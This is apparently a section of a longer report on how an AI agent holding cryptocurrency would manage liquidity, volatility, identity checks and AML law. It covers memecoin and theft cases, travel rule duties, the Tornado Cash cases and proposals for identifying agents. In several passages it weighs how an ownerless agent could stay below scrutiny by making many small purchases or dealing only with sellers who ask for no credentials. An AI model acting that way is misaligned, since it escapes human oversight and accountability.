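The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes. SolanaFloor's *ai agent accidentally gifts entire 441 k memecoin holdings* values the gift at about $441,000 and the proceeds at around $40,000, or 9% of that value. Finance Magnates values the tokens at roughly $250,000, while Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, puts the proceeds at about $50,000. The token's price was changing quickly, so any valuation depends on the exact time used.

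The formula gives a rough estimate of how little money was available to buy the token. If the recipient sold into a single pool and nobody else traded, that pool held between about $44,000 and $56,000, depending on which report is right. But if 5% of the tokens were worth $441,000, the whole supply was worth $8.8 million on paper.

News of the mistake then drew attention to the token. Le reports that the price rose from $0.0038 to $0.011, and SolanaFloor calculated that the same tokens were soon worth almost $550,000. The recipient could not have made that much by selling later, because a sale of 52 million tokens would have pushed down the new price as well, though perhaps by less if new buyers had put more money into the pool.

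### How much bitcoin, ether and Monero the market can take

Most trading in bitcoin and ether takes place in order books rather than pools. An order book is a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. A seller who wants to trade immediately takes the highest offer to buy, then the next highest, and so on. Analysts measure depth by adding up the offers within some distance of the current price. In the example pool, a sale that brings in about $1,000 lowers the price by 1%, so the pool's depth within 1% is about $1,000. Bitcoin's depth on one exchange is thousands of times greater.

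| Market | Date | What was counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin on Coinbase | 29 November 2026 | Offers to buy within 1% | $16.09 million |
| Bitcoin, CoinDesk's measure | 7 October 2026 | Offers to buy and sell within 1% | $11.7 million |
| Bitcoin, CoinGecko's eight exchanges | 2026 | Offers to buy within 0.15% | About $29 million |
| Ether, CoinDesk's measure | 7 October 2026 | Offers to buy and sell within 1% | $5.3 million |
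| Ether, CoinGecko's eight exchanges | 2026 | Offers within 0.15% | $13–14 million |

The Coinbase figure comes from Trading Center's *Bitcoin e criptovalute, gli ordini entro l’1% raccontano una liquidità fragile*, and Arab48 reports CoinDesk's. CoinGape's *Trump Names Ex-SEC Chair Behind Ripple Lawsuit to Lead Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports CoinGecko's. It describes the ether figure as an amount per exchange, but it must be a total, because the article also says ether's depth was 35% to 45% of bitcoin's. The measures cover different exchanges and combine them differently, so adding or averaging the figures would be misleading. Together they suggest that a holder could sell a few million dollars' worth of bitcoin at once and lose well under 1%.

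Depth also changes from month to month. CoinMarketCap's *CMC Monthly Exchange Report June* (2026) shows that the deepest ether order book on any one exchange held $13.79 million in May and $8.31 million in June. Two months later, the exchange Bitget more than tripled its ether depth in a single month, according to CoinMarketCap (2026). Trading Center also stresses that traders can withdraw their offers at any time, so the $16.09 million on Coinbase was not guaranteed to remain available.

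The thieves who robbed Binance still had 18,270 bitcoin after the freezes. At Trading Center's price of $58,673, they were worth about $1.07 billion, or 67 times all the offers to buy within 1% of the market price on Coinbase. The thieves couldn't have sold them all in an afternoon, but new offers replace old ones as trading continues. CoinMarketCap's figures imply about $584 billion of spot trading (immediate purchases and sales) across all coins in August. A legitimate owner could sell a billion dollars of bitcoin over some weeks, or through brokers, without pushing the price down much. The thieves would have more trouble finding a buyer willing to pay them in ordinary money.

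Exchanging one coin for another is much easier. TRM Labs estimates that THORChain earned at least $1 million from swaps linked to the theft, according to CryptoPotato. The thieves moved roughly $600 million through THORChain, so $1 million would be a fee of less than 0.2%.

### Thin markets and weekends

A deep worldwide market doesn't guarantee a good price in every local one. Kraken, a US exchange, keeps a separate order book for each national currency. Heavy selling hit its Canadian-dollar books on the afternoon of Friday 20 November 2026 and continued overnight. Libnanews' *Bitcoin on Kraken* reports that bitcoin fell from over C$83,600 to C$24,250, or about US$17,000, while it traded for more than US$57,000 in another Kraken book. About 592 bitcoin traded in the Canadian-dollar book over 14 hours.

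Along with bitcoin, the US dollar fell on the exchange, selling for as little as C$0.30 when the official rate was about C$1.43. UA.News' *Bitcoin on Kraken’s Canadian market fell to $17,000* reports that the stablecoin USDT fell from C$1.43 to C$0.56. The exchange was therefore short of people offering Canadian dollars for any asset. Kraken found no sign of hacking and refused to cancel the trades, but it didn't explain what had started the selling.

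An agent that sold stablecoins that night to pay a Canadian bill could have lost more than half their value, even though it had avoided bitcoin's price swings. It could have protected itself by setting a minimum price or comparing the order book with any other.

The selling on Kraken began about an hour before US stock markets closed on Friday, but the lowest prices came early on Saturday, when banks and stock markets were shut. Bug's *Bitcoinom se trguje 24/7, no rizik eksplodira dok Wall Street spava* cites data from the trading-infrastructure firm BridgePort showing that the cost of trading bitcoin is about 11% higher at weekends and that effective depth for a $100,000 trade is almost 9% lower. The 11% applies only to the trading cost, so an agent selling $1,000 worth on an ordinary weekend would barely notice. Still, this qualifies the advocates' point about working at all hours, because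 the ledger processes payments every day but fewer people trade at weekends.

### The Monero jump of April 2025

Monero's market is much smaller, and one large buyer seems to have moved it sharply. On 28 April 2025, the pseudonymous investigator ZachXBT reported that someone had probably stolen 3,520 bitcoin, worth $330.7 million. The money was then converted to Monero through at least six instant exchanges, services that swap one coin for another. *Monero Price Surge Likely Attributable to Large Hack* (Reynolds, 2025) reports that Monero's price rose by as much as 40%.

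The explanation is plausible but not certain. Market data showed a surge of orders to buy Monero with bitcoin without a matching rise in the number of active wallets, which points to a few large purchases rather than widespread interest. Large exchanges had already dropped the coin, so there were fewer sell offers to meet the demand.

Nobody has published what the thief paid for the conversion. In a pool that followed the formula, a buyer whose purchase raised the price by 40% would pay on average about 18% more than the starting price. Spending $330.7 million this way, the thief would have received about $51 million less Monero than at the starting price. Sellers who responded to the higher price would have reduced that loss, and the instant exchanges' fees would have added to it. The thief would face the same problem when selling the Monero.

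Anyone looking at a price chart could also see the unusual jump, and ZachXBT connected it to the theft within hours. A purchase that is large for the market visibly moves the price, even though a privacy coin can hide where the payment went.

Monero trading has since spread across many services, and no single order book represents it. Crowdfund Insider reports on quotes that the price index Monivo collected from eight providers in the month to 31 August 2026. The best and worst offers typically differed by 3.65% for a swap from Monero to bitcoin, compared with 2.41% for bitcoin to USDT. A seller who asks only one provider could easily lose a few percent. Individual markets can also be tiny. CoinMarketCap's *TradeOgre* shows two Monero markets on a small exchange in July 2025 with $31,102 and $10,580 in offers to buy within 2% of the price, so a single $50,000 sale would have used up both.

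### The crash of October 2025

Market depth is least reliable when many people want to sell at once. White recounts in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that President Trump announced a 100% tariff increase on China at 4:50 pm on 10 October 2025, after traditional markets had closed. Within 24 hours, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions, a record.

These positions were mostly bets made with borrowed money. Suppose a trader deposits $1,000 to hold $10,000 worth of bitcoin. A 10% fall would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange sells the position before that happens. The sale lowers the price a little further, which may trigger the forced sale of another trader's position, and a chain of such sales is called a liquidation cascade. The $19 billion is the size of the positions that exchanges closed, much more than the traders had deposited.

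*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven recent cascades and describes the process as "subcritical branching", in which each forced sale causes fewer than one further forced sale on average, so the chain dies out. It can still do a lot of damage first. If each sale caused 0.8 more, for example, one initial sale would lead to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 sales in total. In five of the seven cases, prices had begun to recover more slowly from small disturbances beforehand, a pattern that can precede a sudden change. This sign was absent before the October 2025 cascade, so an agent watching for it would have had no warning.

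*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) covers 184 contracts on Hyperliquid, the exchange on which Nof1 ran its trading contest, from 9 October to 3 November. The value of open positions fell from $9.8 billion to $6.1 billion within hours. Offers to buy within 1% of the market price averaged $5.47 million per contract, but the median was only $420,000 because a few popular contracts accounted for most of the total. The median contract effectively relied on about five firms or traders for its offers. If two or three of them withdrew, most of the contract's offers would disappear.

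Hyperliquid also used auto-deleveraging, a last resort in which an exchange closes winning traders' positions because the losers can't pay them in full. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts $2.047 billion of positions closed this way on 10 October, mostly around a five-minute window that began at 21:16 UTC, less than half an hour after the announcement. An agent might hold ether and also bet against it, so that a gain on the bet would cover a loss on the coins. Auto-deleveraging could have closed the bet during the crash and left the agent exposed to any further fall.

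Depth took much longer to recover than the crash took to happen. U.Today's *XRP Liquidity Fails To Recover After Massive October Crash* reports that Kaiko, a data company, measured about $8 million of bitcoin orders within 1% of the price before the crash and roughly $3 million after it, and that depth was still low the following April. Yet Arab48 reports that $801 billion of coins changed hands in the week of the crash, almost three times the weekly average in September 2026. A seller may therefore get a poor price even when trading is heavy. In a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit as *One Year After $19 Billion Crash, Crypto Faces A New Reality*, Julia Zhou, president of the trading firm Caladan, said the speed at which available liquidity disappeared was a bigger issue than the $19 billion.

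### A budget held in coins

An agent can avoid these crowds if it doesn't have to sell on a particular day, but server bills have due dates. Bitcoin's price in the second half of 2026 shows how much that matters:

| Date in 2026 | Bitcoin price | Value of $10,000 in bitcoin bought on 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $58,551 | $10,000 |
| 30 September | About $83,100 | About $14,200 |
| 30 October, after the Binance theft | $76,368 | $13,043 |
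| 20–21 November, overnight low | $55,100 | $9,411 |
| 29 November | $58,673 | $10,021 |

CoinGecko's *2026 Q2 Crypto Industry Report* (2026) gives the June price, and the September price is calculated from the gain of about 42% that CoinGape reports for the third quarter. An agent that bought bitcoin in June and held it until the end of November would have broken even. One that put a year's hosting money into bitcoin at the end of September would have had enough for about eight and a half months by the end of November, before paying any bills.

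Ether moved even more, gaining roughly 70% in the third quarter and then falling from $2,178 on 30 October to about $1,600 three weeks later.

An agent can keep a reserve against such falls. If it has to pay a bill of B dollars and the price might drop by a fraction d first, it needs coins worth

B / (1 − d).

Bitcoin fell 28% between 30 October and its low in November. To be sure of paying a $720 bill, which is a month of computing at a dollar an hour, the agent would have needed about $1,000 in bitcoin at the start. An agent that barely breaks even would struggle to afford the extra $280. It also has to guess how far the price will fall, and a larger fall would still leave it short.

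Trading around price swings can increase losses. Protos' *Coinbase hacker panic-sold ETH during market crash at a $4.5M loss* reports that a thief sold ether at a $5.5 million loss in the October 2025 crash, bought back in at a higher price, and sold again a week later for a further $4.5 million loss. The thief had earlier swapped stolen bitcoin for DAI, a stablecoin, and would have avoided both losses by keeping it. A patient holder can also profit from volatility. The same article cites an estimate that North Korean hackers made $41.6 million by trading ether with $53 million stolen from the lender Radiant Capital.

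Most agents avoid the problem by holding USDC, although its issuer can freeze their funds. For an honest agent with a monthly bill, this is usually a sensible tradeoff.

### Rough size bands

How easily an agent can use its money depends on both the sum and the coin. These thresholds are estimates, and a seller's policy or a bad weekend could change any of them:

| Holding | Easy to spend | Usually needs an identified intermediary | Moves the market if sold at once |
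|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | Up to about $10,000 | Above $10,000 | Above about $10 million |
| Ether | Up to about $10,000 | Above $10,000 | Above a few million dollars |
| Monero | A few thousand dollars, with fewer sellers to choose from | Above that | Above tens of thousands of dollars on a small exchange |
| A token with $200,000 in its only pool | Up to about $2,000, after swapping it for USDC | Seldom relevant, because the pool runs out first | Above about $2,000 |

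The $10,000 threshold is a matter of judgment. A year of computing at a dollar an hour costs $8,760, and an agent could spread that over many small purchases that nobody has much reason to examine. Someone spending $500,000 on computing is more likely to need a contract, a hardware delivery or a supplier's credit approval, all of which require a named customer. The agent could still buy small amounts from many sellers, but it would have to find enough of them, and any of them could ask questions or stop serving it.

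An agent holding bitcoin or ether needs an intermediary for sums far smaller than those that would move the price. An agent with $1 million in bitcoin could convert it to USDC in minutes at close to the quoted price, but still have trouble renting an office. In contrast, an agent whose holding of a new memecoin is worth a fortune at the quoted price may run out of buyers before it has raised enough to prompt an identity check.

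## What the law requires of wallets, exchanges and decentralized finance

Large holders run into identity checks because the law places duties on businesses that handle other people's money, and almost none on the ledger itself. Nobody can serve a court order on Ethereum, so lawmakers regulate exchanges, stablecoin issuers and companies that keep customers' keys, and mostly leave people who hold their own keys alone. The hardest legal disputes concern software that does an intermediary's job without a company running it. An AI agent with its own wallet creates a similar problem, because the customer is software.

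### Users, exchangers and mixers

FinCEN (2013) divided people who deal in virtual currency into three groups. A user obtains it to buy goods or services. An exchanger is in the business of exchanging it for ordinary money or other virtual currency, and an administrator is in the business of issuing and redeeming it. Exchangers and administrators are normally money transmitters, which must register with FinCEN, keep records and file reports. Users have none of these duties. Allen and colleagues see the distinction as an example of US regulation adapting to decentralized systems.

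Whether someone is a user or a money transmitter depends on what they do with the coins. A person who mines bitcoin and spends it on a server is a user, while a business that accepts bitcoin from one customer and passes it to another is a money transmitter. By the same reasoning, an agent that pays its owner's hosting bill doesn't make the owner a transmitter. If the agent took deposits from strangers and forwarded them for a fee, whoever ran it as a business would probably be one.

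FinCEN extended this approach to mixers in 2019. A business that accepts customers' coins and sends them on in a way that hides their source is a money transmitter, but someone who only supplies mixing software isn't, because supplying a tool is different from moving money. The 2019 guidance also treats a company that keeps customers' keys as a transmitter, but not a person who spends their own money from a self-hosted wallet. An x402 facilitator may not be a transmitter either, because it can submit a signed payment but can't redirect it. However, the guidance predates x402 and doesn't address it.

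### One transfer under the travel rule

The travel rule requires financial firms to send the payer's and payee's identities along with a transfer. Suppose a company lets its agent send 5,000 USDC from the company's account at exchange A to a supplier's account at exchange B.

1. Exchange A verified the company's identity when it opened the account, so it already knows who the payer is.
2. Exchange A finds out that the destination address belongs to exchange B, usually by asking its customer and checking with B.
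3. Exchange A sends B the company's name, address and account number, and the supplier's details. This message travels separately from the payment.
4. Exchange A sends the tokens over the blockchain.
5. Exchange B compares the supplier's details with its own records, checks the names against sanctions lists and credits the account.

Neither exchange needs to know that an agent placed the order. The company is the payer.

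If the agent instead moves the 5,000 USDC from exchange A to a self-hosted wallet, there is no second firm to receive the message. A US exchange keeps a record of the transfer, while an EU exchange must also find out whether its customer owns or controls the address.

| Transfer | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange to exchange | Identities travel with transfers of $3,000 or more | Identities travel with every transfer |
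| Exchange to self-hosted wallet | The exchange keeps records at $3,000 or more | The exchange keeps records at any amount, and above €1,000 checks whether its customer controls the address |
| Self-hosted wallet to self-hosted wallet | No travel rule duty | No travel rule duty |

The EU's check would be awkward for a company whose agent has the only copy of a wallet's key. Exchanges often ask a customer to prove control of a wallet by signing a message with its key. The company could have its agent sign, but the signature would prove only that the agent cooperated that time, not that the company could spend the money.

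Most x402 purchases are in the table's last row, so no names are sent with the payment. The travel rule therefore applies mainly when an agent's money enters or leaves an exchange.

### The rules at the end of 2026

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended the travel rule to cryptocurrency firms in 2019. The FATF lets countries set a threshold of up to 1,000 dollars or euros, well below the US figure. Its standards aren't directly binding, so each country has to pass its own law. In June 2025 the FATF rated 40 of 138 jurisdictions "largely compliant" with its cryptocurrency standard and counted 99 that had passed travel rule laws or were in the process of passing them. An exchange that follows the rule may therefore have to deal with one in a country that doesn't enforce it.

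For DeFi, the FATF looks for a person with control or sufficient influence over the service, even if the service is described as decentralized. The EU's main cryptocurrency law, MiCA, excludes services that are fully decentralized and have no intermediary. Under both approaches, regulators must decide how much control is enough for the rules to apply. This is easy when nobody can change a contract, but harder when a developer runs the only popular website for it.

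The EU's travel rule has applied to cryptocurrency since 30 December 2024. From 10 July 2027, another EU regulation will ban banks and cryptocurrency firms from keeping anonymous accounts or accounts that hide transactions, including through privacy coins. The ban doesn't cover companies that only supply wallet software or hardware and have no control over users' coins. An agent could still hold Monero in a self-hosted wallet, but buying or selling it in Europe would be harder.

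The US GENIUS Act of July 2025, which takes effect by 18 January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to obey lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy their tokens. Exchanges may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin in the US unless that company can and does obey such orders. Circle and Tether already had this power, but the Act makes it a condition of doing business. A dollar token that no company could freeze might be more useful to an independent agent, but a licensed US issuer couldn't offer one.

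US law on DeFi developers is less settled. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, under which developers who don't control users' funds wouldn't count as money transmitters. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49–50 on a motion to take the bill up, short of the 60 votes it needed. *The CLARITY Act Stalls in the Senate* (Ullman and Wastler, 2026) attributes the failure to disputes over ethics rules and interest on stablecoins, and calls the bill unlikely to pass in this Congress. The bill is technically still pending because the vote was procedural, according to *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (EconoTimes, 2026), but it was at a standstill in early November, according to *SEC's 'Innovation Exemption' Isn't A Substitute For Legislation* (Lemmers, 2026).

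Two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, are meanwhile working on interim rules. In March 2026 they sorted tokens into five categories, including stablecoins, and the SEC has proposed some exemptions from registration. Ullman and Wastler warn that courts or a later administration could reverse agency rules more easily than a statute, and that state licensing laws will generally still apply. Neither agency can change the criminal law on money transmission, which is DeFi developers' main worry.

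### Tornado Cash in court

The main cases on responsibility for code that runs by itself concern Tornado Cash, an Ethereum mixer. Its developers had given up the power to change its central contracts, so no one could stop strangers from using them.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 and listed the addresses of its smart contracts alongside its website, which made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts. Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, but the court reasoned that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from them. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

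In *Van Loon*, the judges decided only what the Treasury could block under one statute, not whether the developers had committed a crime. They also did not protect contracts that somebody can still change, which include most stablecoin contracts and any agent whose operator can update its software.

In May 2024, a Dutch court had already convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The defence argued that the contracts ran on their own and that he couldn't control what users did with them. The judges answered that he and his colleagues had designed the service to conceal where money came from and had included no means of identifying or stopping criminals. By this reasoning, a developer who gives up control of software can still be responsible for releasing it in that form. Pertsev left detention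 in February 2025 to prepare his appeal.

Blockworks' *Tornado Cash developer found guilty on 1 count in partial verdict* (2025) reports that on 6 August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on whether he had conspired to launder money or to violate sanctions. The conviction carries up to five years in prison. A third developer, Roman Semenov, faces the same charges but has not stood trial.

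Judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled before the trial that the criminal statute doesn't require control over the money, so Storm could be convicted even though he supplied software and never held users' coins. Those facts make the conviction seem to contradict FinCEN's 2019 guidance, but prosecutors had dropped the claim that he should have registered with FinCEN. They argued instead that he helped transmit money he knew to be criminal. Protos' *Jury finds Roman Storm guilty of 1 of 3 counts* describes some of their evidence of what he knew, including T-shirts with a picture of a washing machine and a joke about clean ether. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict whether publishing the contracts would have been enough to convict Storm without his continuing work on the service.

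Prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial of Storm on the two undecided charges, while he asked Judge Failla to acquit him on all three charges. At the hearing, his lawyers argued that maintaining a lawful tool used by ordinary people doesn't make him an accomplice of the criminals who also use it. The prosecutors replied that he had helped the launderers and profited from them. Failla did not rule that day, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. Amanda Tuminelli, head of the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, expected the case to continue because Failla had asked about retrial dates at the end of the year.

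Courts have treated the code and its makers separately. In the US, the Treasury could not sanction smart contracts that nobody owned, but prosecutors could still charge the people who built and promoted them. Losing control of an agent that can't be stopped may not be a defence for the person who released it, especially if they take a share of its income or expect it to commit crimes.

### Who is responsible for an agent's wallet

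Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) summarizes a June 2026 discussion among lawyers, payment specialists and academics, which the law firm sponsored. In their view, an AI agent can't own assets, make contracts or bear liability in its own name under existing law.

The customer is therefore always a person or an organization. If the agent uses an exchange account, the customer is whoever opened it. A self-hosted wallet has no customer in this sense because no firm provides the account, but the money in it may still belong to someone. If an agent buys data with its owner's USDC, the owner is the buyer.

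If one ownerless agent paid another 100 USDC for data, the ledger would show the payment, but the law wouldn't recognize the settlement, according to Clifford Chance. If the data turned out to be worthless, the buyer couldn't sue, and a court couldn't order the seller to pay. But if the buyer had stolen the 100 USDC, the victim might have a claim and could ask a court to return it.

The person or company that runs an agent, called the operator, may need a licence. Participants thought existing rules already covered this for payments from UK bank accounts. Choosing a product for a customer usually needs no permission, but initiating the payment does, so the operator must be a regulated firm or work through one. One participant expected questions of identity to depend on who owns the hardware. That would work for a company with its own servers, but on a decentralized network the owner may be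 a volunteer who knows nothing about the agent.

Liability depends mostly on what the user authorized. If a user sets a limit of £200 and the agent pays £202, a signed mandate would show that the agent exceeded its authority, but not who should bear the loss, whether it is £2 or £20,000. Contracts between the user, the agent's provider and the seller will often settle this. GLEIF cites lawyers who expect courts to look first at the provider's terms of service, which will probably shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Consumer law may limit how much a provider can shift. Participants at the roundtable also expected lawsuits over agents that stay within their instructions but run up large bills while pursuing a goal.

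Lawyers disagree about how much of this is new. The legal scholar Chris Reed, whose work GLEIF reviews, thinks autonomous agents have so far left only a small gap in responsibility, at least in criminal law. His view is persuasive for agents with known owners. Wu (2026), in *Where AI meets blockchain*, agrees that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent, but regards agents from anonymous developers on decentralized infrastructure as an unresolved case. A court might easily decide that such a developer is liable but be unable to identify anyone to summon.

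### Proposals for identifying and supervising agents

"Know Your Agent" is the usual name for proposals that would let a seller or bank check whom an agent represents. In one version, a person signs a digital credential that the agent presents at each purchase. The agent needs no legal identity of its own, so this also works for agents that exist for only a few minutes. A draft from the IETF, which develops internet standards, would instead give each agent its own identity and credentials, separate from its user's.

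GLEIF proposes a version for companies that includes human approval of unusual payments. For example:

1. A treasury officer has a credential proving that she may act for the company.
2. She issues the agent a credential of its own and links it to a mandate to pay approved suppliers up to €5,000 each until the end of March.
3. Before each payment, separate software checks the mandate, the remaining budget and current sanctions lists.
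4. The agent sends anything over €5,000 to a second officer for approval.
5. The company revokes the mandate if the agent misbehaves, and keeps signed records for any dispute.

This would prevent many mistakes and help establish who authorized what, but like any spending cap, it would allow bad payments below the limit. GLEIF also has a stake in the idea, because the credentials would build on the company identifiers it oversees.

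Other proposals put duties on the businesses that deploy agents. Participants at the roundtable suggested insurance or a security deposit for large transactions, a duty to act in the consumer's best interests, and registers of verified agents. They also expected the market to develop a certificate, similar to the security standard for handling card data, that most merchants would require from agents, though agents without one could still trade with the other merchants.

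### Objections from privacy and developer groups

Identity credentials could end much of the privacy people have when they browse or make small payments. If an agent shows the same credential to every seller, the sellers could combine their records and learn what its owner reads, buys and researches. Designers can reduce this risk by having the agent prove only that someone has authorized it to spend a certain amount. GLEIF lists privacy among its requirements, but a system that lets police identify the owner must store the link between agent and owner somewhere. Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* reports that the US Treasury has told Congress that people can use mixers for legitimate financial privacy.

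Developer groups object more to liability than to credentials. Patrick Wilson, general counsel of the Solana Policy Institute, called the prosecutors' argument against Storm "alarming" because it could make otherwise lawful work illegal once enough criminals used the result, with no stated threshold. Storm's lawyers also argue that convicting him would punish the publication of software and so violate the constitutional right to free speech. The complaint about the missing threshold is a good one, because a developer of open-source agent wallets can't tell from the verdict how much criminal use, or how much knowledge of it, would make continued maintenance a crime. The free-speech argument is weaker when a developer also runs and profits from a service.

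Some roundtable participants considered identity a distraction, since the law already deals with software that acts for its owner. Others worried that regulators would put most of the burden on the banks and payment firms they can reach, while the companies that build agents and protocols escaped it. New competitors might then struggle to comply, and one participant asked for lighter rules for firms with few transactions.

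The credential schemes would do little about an ownerless agent that buys only from sellers who don't ask for credentials. Regulators would have to act through its host, its suppliers or a stablecoin issuer.

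## Whether cryptocurrency has helped criminals more than cash and banks do

The experience of human criminals is the closest evidence of how an AI agent shut out of banking would fare, because many criminals can't safely use a bank either. Arguments about criminals' use of cryptocurrency often confuse three questions: what share of cryptocurrency activity is criminal, what share of crime uses cryptocurrency, and which crimes would shrink without it. Crime could be a tiny share of cryptocurrency activity even if some crimes depended completely on cryptocurrency.

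### How much cryptocurrency activity is illicit

Published estimates of the illegal share of cryptocurrency activity range from 0.14% to 46%. The highest comes from Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*. They started with Bitcoin users known to have broken the law, many of them identified through police seizures, and looked for others who traded in the same circles or hid their payments in similar ways. They estimated that illegal activity made up 46% of Bitcoin transactions and 23% of their dollar value, or about $76 billion a year as of April 2017.

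Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, measured all payments between different owners, including owners they couldn't identify, but classed a payment as illegal only if it went to an address they could link to a known criminal. Illegal transactions, scams and gambling together came to less than 3% of volume. They give two reasons why Foley and colleagues' estimate was higher. Foley and colleagues left out payments involving exchanges because they wanted to study purchases, but most bitcoin payments are for trading. Their method also tends to label an address illegal if it deals mostly with other illegal addresses, so it can count the same money several times as a criminal moves it between addresses.

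Suppose the ledger records transfers of $1,000. By Makarov and Schoar's figures, about $900 of that is change or money that people move between their own addresses. Of the remaining $100, about $80 involves exchanges and trading desks. If $3 goes to crime and gambling, its share depends on the denominator:

| Denominator | Amount | Share that is crime or gambling |
|---|---|---|
| All transfers on the ledger | $1,000 | 0.3% |
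| Transfers between different owners | $100 | 3% |
| The same, without trading | $20 | 15% |

Most of the difference between 3% and 23% therefore comes from the denominator. The rest probably comes from how each team identified criminals. Makarov and Schoar must have missed many, because they found about $16 million in ransom payments for all of 2020, while Colonial Pipeline alone paid about $4.4 million the following year.

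The two main analysis firms give similar totals for illicit cryptocurrency volume in 2025. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) estimates $158 billion, and Chainalysis at least $154 billion, according to Help Net Security's *Crypto crime hits record levels as state actors move billions* (2026). The firms differ much more on the illicit share of all volume. For 2024, Chainalysis first estimated $40.9 billion, or 0.14% of volume, in *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). TRM Labs now gives $64.5 billion for the same year, or 1.3%. Those figures imply total volumes of about $29 trillion for Chainalysis and $5 trillion for TRM Labs. TRM Labs leaves out high-speed arbitrage and wash trading, in which traders deal with themselves to fake activity. It also compares illicit receipts with the money leaving exchanges, which gives 2.7% for 2025.

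Even a single firm's estimate of the illicit share can change while the amount of crime it counts stays the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* quotes TRM Labs' share for that year as 1.5%, but TRM's report now gives 1.2%, with the same $158 billion total.

The totals change too, because the firms keep identifying criminal addresses for years afterwards. Torpey's *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025* gives Chainalysis's revised figure for 2024.

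| Year of activity | Firm | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Chainalysis | $24.2 billion | $46.1 billion |
| 2023 | TRM Labs | $34.8 billion | $73.3 billion |
| 2024 | Chainalysis | $40.9 billion | $57.2 billion |

Early reports that crime has fallen are therefore unreliable. Chainalysis warned that its apparent drop for 2024 would probably disappear, and it did. Court verdicts can also change the totals for earlier years, as when Chainalysis added $8.7 billion to its 2022 total after a jury convicted the head of the exchange FTX of fraud.

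Sanctioned entities accounted for most of the jump in 2025. Blockhead's *Sanctions Evasion Through Crypto Surged Sevenfold in 2025, Chainalysis Report Shows* (2026) puts the amount they moved at $104 billion, up 694%. By subtraction, other illicit transfers rose 13%, from about $44 billion to $50 billion. In PYMNTS's *Crypto Crime Hits Record Levels as Nation-States Dodge Sanctions*, Eric Jardine, Chainalysis's head of research, described the change as "a shift in who's doing what", with Russia the most notable newcomer.

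TRM Labs attributes $72 billion of its total to A7A5, a Russian stablecoin pegged to the ruble. It estimates that about 34% of the token's trading volume was wash trading. If that share applies to the whole $72 billion, about $24 billion of the record total came from parties trading with themselves. TRM Labs also says the flows include ordinary economic activity by sanctioned parties, so part of the increase reflects new sanctions on payments that were already being made.

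Chainalysis and TRM Labs both leave most crimes that begin in ordinary money out of their estimates. If a drug gang sells for cash and then buys USDT to pay its supplier, the payment looks like any other unless police reveal what it was for. TRM Labs also excludes laundering and counts only what criminals receive, and Chainalysis's 2025 report excludes Monero. The true total could be much higher, but nobody knows by how much. Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, acknowledges that no single estimate captures the scale precisely, but it relies on both firms' work.

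Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell tracing software to police forces, exchanges and banks. Reporting a record total for criminal activity helps persuade police to buy it, and reporting that this is a small percentage of all cryptocurrency activity reassures the exchanges. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Burns Koven (2026) of Chainalysis recommended blockchain analytics as a way to trace criminal proceeds and find victims. The firms' figures may still be the best available, but outsiders can't check them without the underlying address lists.

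### How much crime uses cryptocurrency

No good worldwide figure exists for money laundering through cash and banks. In the most widely cited estimate, published in 2011, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime put all money laundered in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion, or 2.7% of world output. Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That is about 5% of the UN figure, and the share would be smaller if laundering has grown with the world economy.

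Both estimates are weak because the UN combined older studies of an activity that people hide, and Chainalysis counts only what it can identify. The estimates also depend heavily on definitions. Chainalysis attributes $16.1 billion of the laundering to Chinese-language networks, while TRM Labs counts over $103 billion passing through Chinese-language escrow services and underground banks.

The US Treasury's view is consistent with cryptocurrency having a small share. Blockworks' *Treasury says cash is still the primary tool used for money laundering* reports that the department's 2024 assessments ranked cash first among laundering tools, though they called digital assets a growing threat. According to Orrick's *Treasury releases 2026 national risk assessments* (2026), the 2026 assessment says that criminals use banks, money services businesses, digital assets and AI tools. Zagaris (2026),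 in *U.S. 2026 Money Laundering Risk Assessment Reflects Political Priorities*, notes that the new assessment is shorter than its predecessor and emphasizes different themes, so differences in wording may not reflect changes in crime. Such assessments can show which methods officials often detect, but not how much money goes undetected.

Cash is still popular with criminals even though it is hard to move over long distances. A million dollars in $100 notes weighs about 10 kilograms, and FXStreet (2024) reports that US police are seeing more smugglers move bulk cash by private aircraft.

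| Way to send $1 million abroad | Time | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Hours or days | Couriers and transport | A search, or theft by the courier |
| Bank transfer | Minutes to days | Front companies and false paperwork | The bank refuses, reports or recalls it |
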